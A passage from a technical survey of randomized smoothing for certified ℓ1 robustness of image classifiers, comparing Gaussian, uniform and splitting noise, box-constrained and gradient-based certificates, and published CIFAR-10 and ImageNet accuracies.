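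But the larger radius doesn't guarantee that the combined classifier's prediction stays the same. Suppose both classifiers predict "cat", the Gaussian one with an ℓ1 radius of 0.8 and the uniform one with a radius of 0.3. After an attack of size 0.6, "cat" is still the Gaussian classifier's top class, but the uniform one may now predict "dog", in which case the combined classifier abstains. If the Gaussian classifier's lead for "cat" has become too small to confirm by sampling, the combined classifier may predict "dog". When both classifiers agree, only the smaller radius guarantees that both keep their label. Someone who needs an unchanged prediction should use that radius or only one of the classifiers.

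A network also has to work under both noises. Nandi and colleagues tested this in their supplement on 500 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.5. They counted misclassified images as zero in the mean radii.

| Trained with | Certified with | Accuracy | Mean ℓ1 radius | Mean ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Gaussian | 64.8% | 0.523 | 0.523 |
| Gaussian | Uniform | 65.2% | 0.406 | 0.007 |
| Gaussian | Both | 65.4% | 0.543 | 0.523 |
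| Uniform | Gaussian | 14.8% | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| Uniform | Uniform | 79.4% | 0.568 | 0.010 |
| Uniform | Both | 36.6% | 0.271 | 0.062 |

The network trained on Gaussian noise does equally well under both noises. The one trained on uniform noise is much more accurate under uniform noise but nearly useless under Gaussian noise. This supports the earlier explanation that convolutional networks trained on uniform noise learn to use its sharp edges, which Gaussian noise lacks.

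To get a network that handles both, Nandi and colleagues train on the sum of a Gaussian and a uniform noise vector. They also add a penalty when the network's outputs under the summed noise differ from its outputs under either noise alone. Most of the improvement comes from the penalty. With Gaussian certification at σ = 0.60, the penalty raised the mean ℓ2 radius from 0.570 to 0.742, while accuracy fell from 61.8% to 59.3%.

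Certifying with the summed noise would avoid conflicting labels, because there would be only one smoothed classifier. The noise has independent coordinates with a log-concave density, so the ℓ1 radius is the ρ-quantile of one coordinate. For ℓ2, we can treat the uniform part as randomness inside the base classifier and apply the Gaussian certificate to the Gaussian part. With the training noise that Nandi and colleagues used here (a Gaussian part with σ = 0.5 and a uniform part with σ = 0.433), this gives an ℓ1 radius of 0.86 and an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.64 at ρ = 0.9. Plain Gaussian noise with the same total σ, 0.66, gives 0.85 for both norms. At equal ρ, the summed noise gains about 1% in ℓ1 and has a weaker guarantee in ℓ2, so it would be worth using only if the network classified more accurately under it.

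## Improving on additive cubic noise for ℓ1

The optimality theorem for ℓ1 assumes that we add the noise to the image, that an attacker may push pixels outside the valid range, and that the certificate uses only ρ. Researchers have dropped each assumption. Replacing additive noise with random cuts raises certified accuracy and makes the certificate exact. Restricting attacks to the valid range enlarges radii above 1 without retraining. Estimating a gradient improves the ℓ1 radius of Gaussian noise, though in experiments uniform noise still certifies more images.

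### Cutting the pixel range at random

Levine and Feizi call their method smoothing with splitting noise. It assumes that pixel values run from 0 to 1. When λ is at least 1/2, the method draws a cut s uniformly between 0 and 2λ for each pixel value x. If s is below 1, it splits the range into two cells, and the base classifier receives the centre of the cell that contains x, which is s/2 if x is at most s and (1 + s)/2 if x is larger. If s is 1 or more, the range is not split, and the classifier receives 1/2 whatever x is. When λ is below 1/2, the method makes further cuts at intervals of 2λ.

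Suppose one pixel has five brightness levels (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and 2λ = 1.25. We place the cuts halfway between levels, which leaves five equally likely positions. An attacker changes the pixel from 0.25 to 0.5.

| Cut | Classifier receives, for 0.25 | Classifier receives, for 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0.6875 |
| 0.625 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.875 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |
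| 1.125 (misses) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the cut at 0.375 separates the two values, so the attack changes one input in five. In general, changing a pixel by |v_i| changes the classifier's input with probability |v_i|/(2λ), the chance that the cut falls between the old and new values.

With many pixels, the classifier receives a different input if at least one cut separates an old value from a new one. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so here it is at most ‖v‖₁/(2λ). The correct class can't lose more than this share of the votes, which gives

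R = 2λ(ρ − 1/2),

the same radius as for uniform noise over a cube of half-width λ. In the example, a classifier that is right for all five cuts has a radius of 0.625. A move of 0.5 changes two votes and leaves a majority of three, while a move of 0.75 changes three.

### An exact certificate

The bound on the sum holds even if the events are dependent, so the cuts for different pixels can depend on one another in any way, as long as each cut is uniform on its own.

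Additive noise doesn't have this freedom. Levine and Feizi give an example with two pixels and noise between −0.5 and 0.5, where both pixels receive the same random number. A classifier that checks whether the first noisy value exceeds the second by more than 0.4 is unaffected by the noise, because the two random numbers cancel. It always answers yes for the image (0.8, 0.2) and no for (0.6, 0.4). The ℓ1 distance between these images is 0.4, so independent noise would have limited the change in the vote to 40%. With a shared cut instead of shared noise, the limit still holds, because only cuts between 0.6 and 0.8 or between 0.2 and 0.4 can change the classifier's answer.

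Ordinary image files store each value as one of 256 levels, so with q = 255 steps there are 2λq possible cuts for each value. Trying every combination of independent cuts would take (2λq)^d network runs, which is impossible for an image. Levine and Feizi instead draw a single base cut and derive all the others from it:

s_i = (s_base + v_i) mod 2λ

Here v_i is an offset for pixel i, chosen at random before training and then kept fixed. Each s_i is still uniform, but there are now only 2λq cases in total. Running the network on every case gives the exact share of votes for each class.

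Without the offsets, every pixel would have the same cut. At σ = 3.5, where 2λ is about 12.1, this cut would fall outside the pixel range 92% of the time, leaving the classifier with a uniformly grey image. With the offsets, about 92% of the values are grey in every run, but a different 8% carry information each time. The choice of offsets has little effect on certified accuracy, which varied by at most 0.65 percentage points across three random choices on CIFAR-10.

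At σ = 3.5, the exact count takes 3,091 runs, about 1/32 of the usual 100,000. The measured time per CIFAR-10 image is lower by a similar factor, at 0.41 seconds compared with 13.44 seconds for additive uniform noise. At σ = 0.15, the exact count takes only 132 runs.

An exact count also removes the chance of a false certificate. *LipNeXt* argues that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates is too high for security-critical uses, which need an absolute guarantee. The count also gives the runner-up's exact share, so we don't have to assume that it gets all the remaining votes. Each class's share changes by at most ‖v‖₁/(2λ), so the radius is λ times the gap between the top two shares. If "cat" gets 45% of the votes at σ = 3.5 and the runner-up, "dog", gets 25%, the certified radius is 1.21. The sampling procedure gives this image no certificate, because ρ is below one half.

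The guarantee only covers attacked images whose values are also among the 256 levels. Any image saved in an ordinary file meets this condition, but a system might accept unrounded values. An attacker could then cross a cut by changing a pixel's value by slightly more than half a step, instead of a full step. For such a system, we should halve the certified radius.

### Accuracy, and where the gain comes from

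Levine and Feizi retrained the additive networks, matching the earlier experiments on uniform noise as closely as they could. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, using the best of 15 noise levels at each radius.

| ℓ1 radius | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive uniform | 70.5 | 58.4 | 43.2 | 26.0 | 17.1 |
| Additive uniform, stability training | 71.1 | 60.4 | 47.1 | 38.6 | 27.1 |
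| Deterministic splitting | 72.3 | 63.1 | 51.3 | 42.7 | 33.6 |
| Deterministic splitting, stability training | 71.2 | 61.0 | 49.4 | 42.7 | 36.5 |

Splitting noise outperforms additive noise at every radius, and the gap grows with the radius. Stability training helps additive noise at every radius but helps splitting noise only at large radii, and Levine and Feizi don't know why.

Both noises have the same radius formula, so the gain must have another source. To find it, Levine and Feizi also tested splitting noise with independent random cuts, which they certified by sampling. At medium noise levels, this version did about as well as additive noise, and only the deterministic version did better. Most of the gain at these levels comes from the deterministic version avoiding sampling error and not needing ρ to exceed one half. At high noise levels, the independent version was already well ahead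 of additive noise, so split images must be easier to classify.

It's odd that images with splitting noise should be easier to classify, because they contain no more information than images with additive uniform noise. If we add uniform noise from a cube of half-width λ to a pixel, a result between 1 − λ and λ gives no information about the original value, since every original value is equally likely to produce it. If we replace every such result with 1/2, and shift and halve the rest, we get exactly the distribution of splitting noise. Splitting noise with independent cuts is therefore additive uniform noise followed by a fixed operation on each pixel. A network trained on additive noise could learn that operation in its first layer and do equally well.

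In practice, networks don't seem to learn this operation. At σ = 3.5, the network has to learn to ignore every value in the uninformative range, from about −5.1 to 6.1, whereas with splitting noise it only has to ignore the single value 1/2. Levine and Feizi also tested whether a denoiser placed in front of the classifier could learn the operation. They trained it in three different ways, and a clear gap remained at high noise each time.

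With independent cuts, splitting noise is a special case of additive noise with a helpful first layer, so it doesn't contradict the theory of additive noise. Additive noise can't reproduce the dependence between pixels that makes the exact count possible.

On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi tested 500 images at σ = 0.5, 2 and 3.5, and splitting noise again beat additive noise at each level. Their best certified accuracies were about 49% at radius 1 and 45% at radius 2. Yang and colleagues had reported higher accuracies, 55% and 48%, possibly because Levine and Feizi had only three noise levels to choose from.

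### Keeping attacked images in the valid range

The worst ℓ1 attack on additive cubic noise puts the whole budget into one pixel. With a budget of 4 and pixel values between 0 and 1, the changed pixel is at least 4 or at most −3. No image file can hold such a value, so a system can reject the input immediately. The attacks that matter are therefore those that keep the image inside the box [0,1]^d.

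Croce and Hein made this point about attacks in *Mind the Box* (2021). They designed an ℓ1 attack that searches only the part of the ℓ1 ball inside the box, and used it to show that earlier work had overestimated the robustness of its ℓ1 defences. Certificates that ignore the box instead underestimate robustness, because a proof that also covers impossible images gives too small a radius. In *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints*, Voracek and Hein (2023) derive radii that cover only valid images. They report significant improvements with the same classifiers and noise.

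For uniform cubic noise, we can derive such a radius from the earlier formula for the overlap of the old and new cubes, which is a product of factors 1 − |v_i|/2λ, one for each pixel. For a given budget, this product is smallest when the attacker concentrates the change in as few pixels as possible. Inside the box, no pixel can change by more than 1. With a budget of k + t, where k is a whole number and t is less than 1, the attacker can at worst change k pixels completely and one more by t. The prediction is therefore safe as long as

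(1 − 1/2λ)^k × (1 − t/2λ) > 3/2 − ρ.

For budgets up to 1, this is the ordinary radius formula, so the box helps only beyond radius 1. (It would help a little sooner for an image with no pixel near 0 or 1, because every pixel then has less room to move.)

At σ = 2.5, for example, changing one pixel by 4 uncovers 46% of the cube, while changing four pixels by 1 uncovers 39%. The ρ required for a radius of 4 therefore falls from 0.962 to 0.888. The box also removes the limit on the radius at the cube's half-width, which came from changing one pixel by λ. As the noise gets wider, the largest certifiable radius approaches 2λ ln 2, or about 1.39λ.

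We can estimate the effect on accuracy from Levine and Feizi's figures. Their additive network with stability training at σ = 2.5 gave the best additive results at radii 2.5 to 4. An image that this network certifies to an ordinary radius of 3.36 has a box-constrained radius of 4. We interpolated between the published accuracies to get the percentages in the middle column below.

| ℓ1 radius | Additive uniform, ordinary radius | Additive uniform, box-constrained (estimate) | Deterministic splitting |
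|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38.6 | 41 | 42.7 |
| 3.5 | 33.8 | 38 | 39.5 |
| 4 | 27.1 | 35 | 36.5 |

At large radii, changing the formula alone recovers most of the lead that splitting noise had. However, the gains from the two improvements can't simply be added. The box helps because, with independent noise, the effects of changing several pixels partly overlap. In the deterministic version of splitting noise, all the cuts come from one random number, and an attacker can choose pixels whose cuts matter in different runs. The changed votes then add up without overlap, so the bound on the sum is already nearly exact.

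### Gaussian noise gains more from the box

Inside the box, the squared ℓ2 norm of a change is never more than its ℓ1 norm, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 can't make it larger. An attack with an ℓ1 budget of 4 therefore has an ℓ2 norm of at most 2. If Gaussian noise certifies an ℓ2 radius R₂ of at least 1, it also certifies an ℓ1 radius of R₂² for valid images, instead of R₂.

This can reverse the ranking of the noises. At σ = 2.5, a box-constrained ℓ1 radius of 4 requires a ρ of 0.788 under Gaussian noise and 0.888 under cubic noise. The worst attacks now change four pixels fully. Their directions lie between the axes, where the cube is best, and the corners of the ℓ∞ ball, where a ball does much better than a cube.

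Whether this helps in practice depends on ρ. The Gaussian networks that Zhang and colleagues used as a baseline certified 10% of CIFAR-10 images at ℓ2 radius 2, so they would certify only 10% at a box-constrained ℓ1 radius of 4, no better than a classifier that always predicts the same class. Additive uniform noise certified 17% at that ℓ1 radius, even with the ordinary formula and standard training.

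### Using the gradient as well as ρ

*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) keeps Gaussian noise but estimates the gradient of the smoothed classifier in addition to ρ. The gradient gives how fast the correct-class probability changes as each pixel changes.

The gradient helps because the worst-case classifier for a given ρ is unusual. Against ℓ1, it depends on a single pixel and switches from right to wrong at a threshold, so its gradient is zero except at that pixel. At ρ = 0.9, the gradient's entry there has magnitude 0.175/σ. A real network usually spreads its gradient over thousands of pixels. If we can show that no entry is nearly that large, we can rule out the single-pixel classifier and look for the worst one that remains.

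Suppose every entry is nearly zero. A classifier that is wrong only on one side of a threshold would have a nonzero slope, so the worst remaining classifier must be wrong on both sides, with the two slopes cancelling. At ρ = 0.9, it is wrong when the noise in one pixel exceeds 1.645σ in either direction, which happens 5% of the time on each side. An attacker must shift that pixel by 1.64σ towards one side before half the votes are wrong, compared with 1.28σ for the one-sided classifier. The table gives the ℓ1 radius in units of σ for this ideal case.

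| ρ | Gaussian, ρ only | Gaussian, gradient entries near zero | Cube, ρ only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 1.27 | 1.04 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.64 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 2.58 | 1.70 |

With this extra information, Gaussian noise can give a larger ℓ1 radius than the cube at every ρ in the table. The relative gain is largest at small ρ, as Mohapatra and colleagues also found when they computed certified regions.

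The radius can be larger still if the gradient's total length is substantial. When that length is as large as possible, the base classifier must be a half-space facing along the gradient. This fully determines the smoothed classifier's behaviour, and an attacker gains nothing by moving at right angles to the gradient. Between these extremes, Mohapatra and colleagues find the worst region with a generalised Neyman–Pearson lemma and solve the resulting equations numerically. For ℓ1, the calculation needs ρ as well as the gradient's largest entry and Euclidean length.

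### What the gradient costs to estimate

The base classifier returns only labels, so it has no useful gradient of its own. But for Gaussian noise, the gradient of the smoothed classifier is an average over noisy copies:

gradient = E[δ × f_c(x + δ)] / σ²

Here f_c is 1 when the base classifier gives the correct class and 0 otherwise. If the classifier tends to be correct when the noise brightens a certain pixel, brightening that pixel raises the probability of the correct class.

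The average is very noisy in thousands of dimensions. Mohapatra and colleagues say a direct estimate would take 10 billion samples for CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion for ImageNet. They avoid this by estimating only the two numbers that the ℓ1 radius depends on. The number of samples needed to estimate the largest entry grows only with the logarithm of the dimension. With 200,000 samples on CIFAR-10, their formula bounds the error at about 0.01/σ, which is small compared with 0.175/σ.

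To estimate the gradient's Euclidean length, Mohapatra and colleagues split the samples into two groups, estimate the gradient from each, and take the inner product of the two estimates. The errors in the two groups are independent, so their products average out to zero, leaving the squared length. Squaring the entries of a single estimate and adding them up would also add up thousands of squared errors.

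They used 200,000 samples per image for CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million for ImageNet, 2 and 12.5 times the usual number. Deterministic splitting needs at most about 3,100 runs at the noise levels tested.

They used the Gaussian networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained, and got a substantial increase in certified ℓ1 accuracy but only a marginal one in ℓ2. This makes sense if the networks' gradients are nearly as long as possible but spread over many pixels. An ℓ2 attacker can move directly against such a gradient, while an ℓ1 attacker who changes one pixel can exploit only that pixel's small share of it.

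Even so, the ℓ1 accuracy stayed below that of uniform noise. Mohapatra and colleagues recommend the method for systems that face several kinds of attack, since uniform noise does badly against ℓ2. For ℓ∞, the calculation needs the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, which still takes many samples to estimate. They used 4 million samples per CIFAR-10 image to show a small gain.

In principle, a certificate could also use second and higher derivatives. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that all the derivatives at one point determine a Gaussian-smoothed classifier everywhere, so the dimension limit on ℓ∞ radii doesn't apply to such certificates. Their proof doesn't show that the higher derivatives can be estimated with a practical amount of computation.

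The gradient can't improve the certificate for uniform noise. When the noise cube moves, the rate at which the vote changes depends only on the base classifier's predictions on the cube's faces. As the cube keeps moving, its faces reach new points where the predictions may be completely different, so the initial rate doesn't constrain later rates. Gaussian noise has no faces, and the rate for its smoothed classifier can only change gradually.

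### The best published ℓ1 accuracies

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports the highest ℓ1 figures from 2025–26, using uniform noise. The table compares them with other results on CIFAR-10, in percent, taking each method's best variant at each radius.

| Method | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* (2026) | 86.1 | 85.0 | 82.7 | 81.0 | |
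| Hong and colleagues (2025) | 84 | 82 | 66 | 56 | 46 |
| Levine and Feizi (2021) | 72.3 | 63.1 | 51.3 | 42.7 | 36.5 |
| Yang and colleagues (2020), with pre-training | 74 | 62 | 48 | 40 | 33 |

On ImageNet, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing reports 71.6% at radius 0.5, 66.3% at radius 1 and 49.9% at radius 3.

Neither of the top two rows is a reliable record, because the bound in Laplace-Bridged Smoothing doesn't cover the error of its linear approximation. For ℓ1 that error must be very large. The method uses the ordinary radius formulas, so to certify a radius of 3 with uniform noise, it needs a cube of half-width at least 3. The network, which was not trained on noise, would have to recognise images whose pixel values have shifted by up to three times their full range. At that radius, the actual votes of such networks certify only 9.1% of images, while the approximation certifies 81.0%. The paper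 proves that one step of its approximation is accurate, but only when the network's outputs vary little under the noise.

The strongest version of Hong and colleagues' method chooses its noise based on the clean image, so its certificates may not hold for a system that receives only the attacked image.

Levine and Feizi's deterministic splitting still has the best CIFAR-10 results in the table from radius 1 upwards, among methods whose proofs cover the deployed classifier. Among the same methods, additive uniform noise with pre-training is slightly ahead at radius 0.5, but it uses extra data. Box-constrained certificates could change this ranking at large radii.

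On ImageNet, the best certificates against ℓ1 may come from work on ℓ2. DensePure, a 2023 method that removes Gaussian noise with a diffusion model, certifies 67.0% of images at ℓ2 radius 1 and 42.2% at ℓ2 radius 2. Every ℓ2 certificate also holds for ℓ1 at the same radius, so DensePure beats the 55% that additive uniform noise certified at ℓ1 radius 1. If perturbed images must stay in the valid range, an ℓ2 radius of 2 implies an ℓ1 radius of 4, so DensePure certifies 42.2% there, compared with 39% for additive uniform noise with the ordinary formula. DensePure does better because its denoiser and classifier are much stronger, not because of the shape of its noise.
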